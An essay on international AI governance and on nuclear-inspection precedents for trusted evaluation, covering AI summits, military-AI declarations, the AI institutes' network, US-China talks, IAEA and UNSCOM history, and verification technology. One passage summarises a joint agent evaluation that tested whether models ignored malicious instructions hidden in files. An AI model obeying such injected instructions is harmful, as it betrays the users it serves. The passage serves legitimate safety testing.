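Britain invited China to the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, over the objections of some Conservative politicians. China, Britain and the United States all signed the summit's declaration, along with 25 other countries and the European Union. The declaration covered cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control over AI, but not its military use.

Britain and South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. China did not join the leaders' session, where ten countries, including Britain and the United States, and the European Union agreed a declaration. China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting the next day but didn't sign the ministers' statement. South Korea hosted a separate summit on military AI in September.

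At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement with about 60 other countries, while the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. The complaint was reasonable, but refusing to sign put Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, on the American side of a public split with China. France also held an event on military AI alongside the summit, where about two dozen countries backed a declaration on human control of AI weapons.

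The New Delhi summit of February 2026 won much wider agreement. Daily Sabah (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". Britain sent its deputy prime minister, David Lammy. The declaration probably drew much of its support because it contained no concrete commitments. A separate summit in Spain had dealt with military AI two weeks earlier.

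The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for it, neither of them military: using AI for prosperity and keeping it trustworthy and safe.

Leaving weapons off the agenda at these meetings has made it easier for China and the United States to sign the same text, as they did at Bletchley and New Delhi. It also lets a state sign a statement about safe AI without answering questions about its targeting software.

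### Separate talks on military AI

States discuss those questions at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, and more than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its "Call to Action". More than 60 endorsed the text from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but China did not.

The third summit, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, did worse. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that only about a third of the countries attending signed. Some delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries wary of joint agreements. The *A Coruña Declaration* page of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 states, but not the United States or China. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies,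 notes that this is the first REAIM text that neither country has endorsed, and doubts that there will be a fourth summit.

China still sent a delegate to Spain, who argued for "human-centered" military AI and for prudence, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Whether a state signs a voluntary text doesn't prove how carefully it will act. But the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have been more willing to sign general texts on AI than this one on its military use.

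Britain did sign, without the United States. So did Switzerland and Singapore.

The UN holds its own talks on military AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. In late 2025 it called for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. A separate UN group had until 2026 to agree on the elements of possible rules for autonomous weapons. It works by consensus, so any one military power can block an agreement.

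### The network of AI institutes

A smaller group of governments has gone beyond declarations and tested models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, dropping "Safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had already done. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a response to the pace of AI development and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

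China isn't a member of the network, although it now has its own institute. All eight member countries other than the United States endorsed the REAIM text in A Coruña. The network's members therefore don't always follow Washington, though most are American allies.

The network has published three joint tests:

- A pilot in 2024, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, compared how different methods affected the results. According to Singapore AISI, it ran the model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (which has nothing to do with the Chinese company).
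- The second measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
- The third, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leak tests. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. A model passed a harmful task by refusing it. On harmless tasks, it sometimes had to ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or ask what the user meant before sending something private.

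The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller one about 23%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best results were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. Some of the failures also came from incompetence, as the agent couldn't carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

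The researchers also had two other AI models judge the agents, and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. One judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators. An evaluator that relied on them alone could have made a model look less safe in Chinese than it was, even without a political motive. The human annotators caught the problem, but no Chinese institute was there to check their work.

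Joining a test doesn't give a country much control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in the three exercises and finds that the institutes leading them also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise and checked the answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Canada was in much the same position, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. Both may have chosen those roles, but a report signed by nine members looks like nine confirmations when only some of them could have repeated the tests. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, isn't a member of the network.

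The United States took part in the pilot but not in the third exercise. It was still a member in 2026, when the network met again in Seoul and finished its first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's abilities. Canada's institute also argued that evaluators should publish their aims and methods as fully as possible but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon.

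All this is useful, and China can read the published parts, but it tells us little about whether the network could be neutral in a dispute. The third report identifies its models only by letter and says that their abilities were not the main focus. No government had much to lose from the results. A joint verdict on a named American or Chinese model would be a much harder test, and the network hasn't published one.

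### China's own organisation

China has meanwhile set up a body that it hosts. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Caixin Global (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among them. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which describes the members as mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. At that point WAICO had a permanent headquarters but had not decided who would lead it.

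China's foreign ministry says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)), but WAICO is outside the UN system. China can argue that WAICO is consistent with this position, because UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing of its founding agreement, which follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Still, hosting WAICO in Shanghai gives China advantages that it would not have at the UN.

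WAICO has much the same problem with Washington as the institutes' network has with Beijing. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, notes that some Americans see WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and mineral supply. Britain and Singapore took part in Pax Silica's founding summit. WAICO does offer something to countries outside the institutes' network. It has not yet tested a model, so it can be compared with the network only by which countries take part, not by results.

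### America and China talk directly

An account from Fudan University traces official US-China talks on AI to a presidential meeting in San Francisco in November 2023. In May 2026, China announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to a new dialogue between their governments. Washington did not issue a matching statement at first. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, interpreted this as a sign that Washington was less prepared.

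In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents, while keeping export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi agreed to the system at their Washington summit later that month. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they had settled on the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI".

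In November Bessent said that the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release. His department is one of the three that Trump told to build the classified hacking benchmark, along with the NSA. The Americans can discuss general methods with China, such as how many attempts to allow a model, but they are very unlikely to show China the benchmark or the threshold.

Gathering intelligence is another motive for talking. Former American officials argued in July that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials can presumably learn about America the same way, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose as little as possible.

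Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". That is more than any of the AI summits achieved on weapons. But "major" is open to interpretation, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Testing a model also would not show whether an officer considers its advice or approves everything it suggests.

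The competition continued in the week of the meeting, when the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rivals can evidently agree to warn each other about accidents without trusting each other's tests. A rival also has reason to believe a government's warning that it has lost control of a model, because admitting this is against the government's own interest.

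### Is Britain an honest broker?

Britain's record since 2023 gives some support to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's honest-broker argument. The government got China to sign the Bletchley Declaration, helped several countries set up institutes like AISI, and endorsed the text on military AI in A Coruña that the United States rejected. The network's members, including the United States, let Britain coordinate their work. CEPA reports that AISI is respected in both Washington and Brussels, which is plausible, although a Google policy fellow wrote the article and AISI tests Google's models.

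Although Britain is not a superpower, it is not independent of the United States. It belongs to the Five Eyes and depends on American models, to which it temporarily lost early access in 2026. If China and the United States disagreed about whether a Chinese model was dangerous, Beijing would have good reason to reject Britain's institute as referee, because the institute assessed Kimi K3 jointly with the Americans.

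Britain's defence plans make it harder for Britain to convene other states on AI. Its "digital targeting web" is due by 2027, the year it will lead the G20's discussions of AI. China might reasonably ask whether Britain's proposals would restrict that system too, or only other countries' systems.

None of this has to stop Britain from hosting summits. China attended the Bletchley summit knowing that Britain had intelligence services and an army, and China and the United States both belong to the G20 although they are rivals. A host doesn't have to be impartial if its guests can read the text and refuse to sign it. A broker needs more trust because it vouches for facts to each side. Britain is well placed to be a broker between the United States and Europe, but I doubt that it could be one between the United States and China, especially on military AI.

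### Switzerland, Singapore and the UN panel

Switzerland has a better claim to political distance. It belongs to no military alliance, and its president, Guy Parmelin, wants the Geneva summit to concentrate on international law. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that he also urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few powers don't control the rules. Switzerland does take sides on some issues. It chairs the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that promotes human rights online, and spoke for it at a UN meeting in July 2026 (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). It isn't a member of the institutes' network. Switzerland could probably convene both superpowers more easily than Britain could, but it would need somebody else to test the models.

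Singapore is probably the most promising of these states for a technical exercise with a Chinese institute. It has led or helped to lead all three of the network's joint tests, and in 2025 it hosted a conference where American and Chinese scientists helped to draw up a shared list of AI safety research priorities. But it also lets American forces use its bases, and it attended the US-led Pax Silica summit. Fraud and accidents with AI agents would be especially suitable subjects for the exercise, because no participant would have to reveal a weapon.

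The UN's scientific panel draws its authority from a much larger membership. The General Assembly created it in 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. China's preference for the UN should help the panel in Beijing, but it is less welcome in Washington, which voted against the list of members in February 2026. The panel can assess published evidence, but it has no laboratory and no right to see an unreleased model. The General Assembly limited it to non-military AI, a subject most states could accept, and left military AI, the hardest part of the dispute, to its disarmament talks.

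## Nuclear precedents for separating inspection from weapons

The UN's AI panel can't demand to see a model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, has its own laboratories and a legal right of entry in most of the world, yet some governments suspect its inspectors of helping their enemies. Nuclear inspection has faced this kind of suspicion for decades, within countries as well as between them.

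### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, mainly to make nuclear weapons. In a 1954 law, Congress told the commission to keep making them, to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants, and to protect the public from the plants' dangers. Competition with the Soviet Union was a large part of the motive. Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and feared that other countries would drift towards the Soviets if they won.

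Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that the three jobs "proved to be incompatible when they were carried out by a single agency". They wrote as historians for the commission's successor as safety regulator, which has some interest in making the old arrangement look bad, but the episodes they describe are hard to dismiss.

In January 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside experts reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. In June, while the application was still under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commission refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to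 Congress only if Congress would keep it confidential. In August it approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before running the reactor. One of the three who voted for approval admitted that waiting for better evidence might "delay a very important program".

Congress considered splitting the commission after this, but its staff advised that there were too few qualified people to staff a separate regulator. Instead, a 1957 law made the expert panel permanent and its licensing reports public. The commission disliked both changes but accepted them because they came with an insurance scheme that the industry badly wanted. The reactor, Fermi 1, partly melted in October 1966, though it released very little radiation.

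The second episode did more damage. If a pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water, an emergency system was supposed to flood the hot core before it melted. In late 1970 and early 1971, the commission's researchers tested this on a small, electrically heated model. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, and differed in other ways, so the result didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the commission had taken money from research on this problem to pay for work on breeder reactors, and it tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. When the news came out, critics had good reason to suspect that the commission was hiding other problems.

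By then people doubted the commission even when it was probably right. Two scientists at one of its laboratories claimed that the radiation it allowed from power plants could cause tens of thousands of extra cancers a year. Most specialists thought this estimate was far too high. Yet after a government radiation expert debated a critic, a student said, "Dr. Bond sounds good, but we can't believe him. He works for the government."

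Supporters and critics of nuclear power eventually agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics wanted stricter rules, while President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted faster licensing. President Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety rules for civilian plants in January 1975, and a separate agency took over the weapons and the research. That agency became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

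The Atomic Energy Commission's record is better evidence about how promoting an industry affects safety regulation than about how making weapons does. Walker and Wellock write that the commission put both duties ahead of safety regulation, but in the breeder and cooling episodes it was protecting the nuclear power programme rather than its weapons work. Weapons work probably contributed less directly, through a habit of secrecy. The closest parallel for an AI evaluator is an office that must both test American models and help American companies win.

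After the split, officials in charge of development could no longer overrule the new regulator on safety, but the president still had power over it. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* reports that President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the regulator's rules in May 2025 and dismissed one of its commissioners, Chris Hanson, in June, the first time a president had removed a sitting commissioner.

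### Outside reviewers in the weapons plants

The 1974 law left the weapons plants largely to regulate themselves. In 1988, amid growing concern about the safety of workers and neighbours, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the plants and advise the energy secretary from outside the department. The secretary is still both "operator and regulator" of the plants, according to the law quoted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026).

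The president fills the board's five seats with the Senate's consent. Its staff have security clearances, so the department can't turn them away just because the work is secret. Sosson reports that the board has resident inspectors at five sites, who watch dangerous work as it happens, and that the department typically gives the board over 3,000 documents a year. The board can also hold public hearings and issue subpoenas.

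The board can't order anyone to do anything. If the secretary rejects one of its recommendations, the secretary must by law publish an explanation, and usually nothing further happens. The board reviews the designs of new plants, but Title 42 of the U.S. Code bars that review from delaying or preventing construction. Its remit excludes the safety of the weapons themselves, naval reactors, and the transport of nuclear explosives.

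A report from October 2025 suggests that the board had not become a rubber stamp, though a body with so little power easily could. The report concerned the plutonium plant at Los Alamos, which Congress wants to be making 30 bomb cores a year by 2030. According to Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, the board found that the department was putting new production capability ahead of safety work and had delayed improvements to fire protection in case of an earthquake. It also found that parts of the department's safety case rested on assumptions that "cannot be technically verified". The board published these criticisms of a high-priority weapons programme without revealing how to build a weapon.

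By then the board was barely functioning. It needs three members for a quorum but had had only two since January, and one of them reached the end of his term a week after the report. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would lose the power to make formal recommendations. Members used to stay on until a successor arrived, but GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, notes that a recent law prevents this in most cases. A president can therefore disable the board, intentionally or not, by nominating nobody.

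The board has also had trouble getting access to information. Congress strengthened its rights in 2019, after the department had tried to narrow them, and promised it "prompt and unfettered access". But Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's*, reports that the board's chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that the department had refused it unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work at the Nevada nuclear site and operating databases. Even with clearances and a clear statute, a reviewer who depends on the department for documents needs someone willing to force the department to hand them over.

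### How the IAEA inspects

The IAEA, founded in 1957, also promotes nuclear power, so it has some of the old commission's conflict of interest, but it has no weapons. Its main inspection work comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons and agrees to let the IAEA check that it hasn't diverted material to make them.

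Nuclear inspection is mostly bookkeeping. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors visit, compare the records with what they find, and weigh and measure a sample of the items. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They also wipe surfaces with cloths to pick up particles that could reveal undeclared work, and send the cloths to a network of laboratories. Chemical weapons inspectors have taken this approach further.

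For each plant and period, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 108 kg, 2 kg is missing, which is less than the 8 kg the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. But a large reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kg a year, and a measurement error of 0.1% at that scale could hide 8 kg, so inspectors need cameras and seals as well as scales.

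Inspectors can account only for nuclear material they know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. In 1997 the agency's members approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, but it applies only to states that accept it.

### Why weapon states inspect themselves

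The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear weapon states to accept inspection. It allows them to make bombs, so an inspector who found that one had moved plutonium into a weapon would not have found a violation. But all five have made voluntary offers to accept some inspection. In the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspection would burden their nuclear industries and expose their commercial secrets, while American and British companies would face neither problem. In 1967 the United States and Britain responded by promising to open their own civilian plants to inspectors.

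Each nuclear-weapon state lists the plants that the IAEA may choose from and leaves out anything with a military purpose. With its limited budget, the agency inspects only a few of them. These visits spread the burden of inspection a little more fairly, but other countries learn almost nothing about the weapons from them. States without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil and Japan, must account for all their nuclear material. Their diplomats have resented this difference for decades, but most of these states have stayed in the treaty because they benefit from knowing that their neighbours aren't building a bomb.

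States under inspection can protect themselves by refusing individual inspectors. The IAEA sends a government the name, nationality and qualifications of each person it proposes. The government can reject that person, even after first accepting them, and the agency then has to propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals hinder inspections, the matter goes to the agency's board of 35 governments.

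The right to reject individual inspectors lets a state keep out someone it suspects of spying without rejecting inspection altogether. It also lets a state remove the people who know its plants best. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval for several inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They made up about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors there, according to its director general, Rafael Grossi. Iran's agreement with the agency allowed the withdrawal, which weakened the inspections.

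### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. UNSCOM had no trained staff, so governments lent it experts and often kept paying them.

The people who could recognise a biological weapons plant or a missile part mostly worked for defence ministries. Scott Ritter, who became one of the leading inspectors, told Yale Oral History that he had only just left active service as a US Marine intelligence officer when he joined UNSCOM in September 1991. He had also helped to carry out a missile treaty in the Soviet Union. His background made him well qualified but also gave Iraq an obvious reason to distrust him. With inspectors like him, UNSCOM supervised the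 destruction of about 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

Iraq hid weapons documents and materials and moved them by lorry to avoid searches. The security units that did this also protected Saddam Hussein, so the radio conversations that might tell inspectors where the materials were going might also tell an intelligence agency where he was.

According to TIME, Ritter persuaded Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, to provide radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in their backpacks. Lippman and Gellman (1999) report in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis in 1996 and 1997. By the end of 1997 the inspectors' leaders thought this was too dangerous, because an Iraqi search would have exposed the equipment.

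According to Vest and Madsen (1999), the American government then took control of the intelligence work in spring 1998, or perhaps earlier, and used it less to help the inspectors than to prepare for bombing. UNSCOM had agreed to the original eavesdropping but reportedly knew nothing of another American operation. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes how American technicians who installed and ran equipment for UNSCOM hid antennas in it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. That information had nothing to do with banned weapons.

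The stories came out in January and March 1999. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials confirmed receiving intelligence through UNSCOM but called it a by-product of the inspections. Richard Butler, then head of UNSCOM, denied that its inspectors were spies. When the hidden antennas became public, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM, but wouldn't discuss whether UNSCOM had known, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* The evidence for the authorised eavesdropping is therefore very strong, while the evidence for the secret operation comes from unnamed officials and documents that the Washington Post saw.

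An inspector hunting for hidden missiles and an air force planner choosing targets may want the same recording, so Butler could honestly say that his people were looking for weapons even if Iraq was right that their work was helping someone to bomb it. In December 1998 the inspectors left, American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days, and UNSCOM never went back.

Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM's inspections from the start and stopped cooperating in October 1998, before the main disclosures of spying, so Vest and Madsen's claim that the spying "killed" UNSCOM is too simple. But Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and many governments had treated this as an excuse. The disclosures gave Russia and other countries that wanted to end the sanctions a much better argument, and a successor to UNSCOM had to be different. Vest and Madsen also mention accusations that France and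 Russia themselves used inspectors to spy.

### What UNMOVIC changed

The Security Council created UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, in December 1999. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat and former head of the IAEA, led it. Its inspectors worked under UN contracts, and the UN paid their salaries from Iraq's oil revenue, so they did not depend on their own governments for pay. They also took a training course before they went to Iraq.

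Blix kept accepting intelligence from governments, because inspectors can't search a whole country without tips. Governments could suggest sites to visit, but he insisted that they couldn't expect UNMOVIC's information in exchange. This reduced the risk that inspectors would again end up collecting intelligence for a government, but it also gave intelligence agencies less reason to help. UNMOVIC also could no longer borrow whichever specialist a defence ministry had available.

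The new rules did not satisfy Saddam, who accused the inspectors of intelligence work in January 2003. A host that benefits from this accusation will probably make it whatever the rules are. But the rules gave other governments better reason to believe the inspectors, and UNMOVIC's reports didn't suit either side. That January, Blix told the Security Council that Iraq still didn't seem to accept that it had to disarm. By the time UNMOVIC withdrew in March, its inspectors had visited 411 sites without finding the weapons stockpiles that American and British leaders had described. Later American searches, which had access to the whole country, didn't find any either.

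### The Niger documents

The IAEA had also returned to Iraq, where its best-known finding contradicted a claim by its most powerful member, the United States. The American and British governments had said that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa. When the IAEA asked for the evidence, the United States handed over documents in February 2003 that seemed to show a sale by Niger, but expressed doubts about them, according to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003).

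IAEA staff compared the format, contents and signatures of the documents with those of genuine letters from Niger's government, VOA reported. They also discussed the claim with Iraq and Niger. On 7 March the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic" and that the allegations based on them were unfounded. The same day, he rejected a second American claim, which President Bush had made in two major speeches (Warrick, 2003, *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*). Four days later, the CIA stated in a memorandum that it did not dispute the finding about the documents.

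ElBaradei's finding was unwelcome to the United States, which was the IAEA's largest funder and was about to go to war partly on the basis of claims like the one he rejected. He had some protection because he answered to a board of many governments and the agency paid his staff. It also helped that a forged letter is easier to expose than a mistaken estimate, and that anyone with access to real letters from Niger could repeat the comparison.

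The finding didn't stop the invasion, which began less than two weeks later. The IAEA couldn't have reached the finding much sooner, because it had to wait for Washington to produce the papers. The Bush administration later opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but other governments wouldn't support that position, and the administration dropped its opposition in 2005.

### Iran's case against the agency

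On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian officials said that a biased report by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had given the attackers a pretext, and complained that he wouldn't condemn the attacks. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

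Grossi replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and that nothing in the agency's reports justified an attack. He said nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. He also said the treaty still required Iran to accept inspections, whatever its parliament had decided.

The dispute continued through 2026. In August, Iran's atomic energy chief said that inspectors could not visit the bombed sites without an agreed wartime procedure (Press TV, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026). In September, Iran called demands for routine inspections during continuing attacks "irrational". In November, its envoy, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the gap in monitoring would reverse cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Press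 TV is Iranian state media, so these reports are reliable on what Iran claims but do little to show that its claims are correct.

Iran hasn't published evidence against the IAEA as strong as the American admissions about UNSCOM. But part of its complaint doesn't depend on whether inspectors spied. Even honest inspectors report where the uranium is and how well the building protects it, and both details would help an air force plan an attack. Iran can also reasonably object to a system in which two nuclear-armed states bomb the plants that inspectors visit. One of them, Israel, has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no one inspects its weapons programme.

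The agency's case for access is still strong. Before the June 2025 attacks, it estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. If inspectors can't find out what happened to it, other governments will rely on their own intelligence and some will assume the worst, which would hurt Iran too.

### Earthquake detectors that everyone can read

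Inspectors matter less when every state can see the evidence for itself. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is meant to make this possible for nuclear explosions. It isn't in force because several states that have to ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. But most of the 321 monitoring stations planned around the world are already running. Some detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea or very low-frequency sounds in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

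An underground explosion sends out fast pressure waves, followed by slower shear waves. The gap between their arrival times shows how far away the explosion was, and several stations together can fix its position. The waves also help to tell a bomb from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and makes relatively strong pressure waves, whereas an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault and makes stronger shear waves. Seismologists can then estimate the size. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is

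m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. North Korea's test of September 2017 had a magnitude of about 6.1. That gives a yield of roughly 160,000 tonnes, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb, though the answer changes with the rock and the depth.

The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes it on to every state that has signed the treaty. The centre lists and locates events but doesn't accuse any state. Each government has to decide what an event was, and can use its own scientists and other stations to do so. A state that tampered with the station on its territory would also have to explain why the data didn't match that from stations in neighbouring countries.

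Shared data can help clear a state of a suspected violation as well as expose a real one. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had carried out a secret test at its Arctic test site, Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists outside the government examined recordings from several countries and placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the site. That autumn a panel advising the CIA agreed that the event hadn't been a nuclear test. If the recordings had all been secret American ones, Russia could only have denied the charge, and few people in Washington would have believed the denial.

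The method can miss small explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020. The treaty's organisation replied that its network could reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that the signals it had recorded that day were far too weak to identify. A state can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Governments therefore still have to decide whether to believe each other about small tests.

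### A box that neither side trusts

Seismic data is easy to share because earthquakes aren't secret, but the secrecy of nuclear warheads makes it very hard to check that a state has really dismantled one. A warhead's radiation can show an inspector that it contains plutonium, but the full measurement would also reveal details of the design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others make nuclear weapons, so Britain couldn't show Norway such a measurement even if it wanted to.

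In 2007 the two countries began to look for a way around this. Hoibraten (2011) describes their project as the first on dismantling warheads to involve both a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. They worked on an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows the inspector only the result, as a green or red light.

Britain and Norway also rehearsed an inspection through the UK-Norway Initiative, and they swapped roles for the main exercise in June 2009. Norway played a weapon state called Torland, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so that nobody could reveal a real secret. In a second exercise, in 2010, Britain played the weapon state, and the planners paid more attention to how safety and security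 rules would hinder the inspectors.

The hard part was deciding who should supply the information barrier. If the inspector brings it, the host must worry that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter. That fear is plausible, given what American technicians reportedly hid in UNSCOM's equipment. If the host provides it, the inspector must worry that it will show a green light for anything, or for any object the host has secretly marked. The UK government therefore wanted both sides to approve the equipment and to satisfy themselves that it was "incapable of acquiring sensitive information". British and Norwegian engineers designed their barrier together and kept it simple, because a simple device has fewer places to hide anything.

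Making several copies of the box helps further. Suppose the host builds ten identical boxes. The inspectors pick one at random to measure the warhead and take four of the others home to pull apart. The host keeps the box that measured the warhead, so no secret can leave inside it. If the host has rigged two of the ten, there is a 20% chance that the inspectors use a rigged one. If they do, there is a 56% chance that the other rigged box isn't among the four they take home. The host escapes detection only if both happen, a chance of about 11%, and rigging more or fewer boxes lowers that chance. However, the inspectors have to recognise a rigged box when they open it, which is feasible with a few simple circuits but much harder with a modern computer chip.

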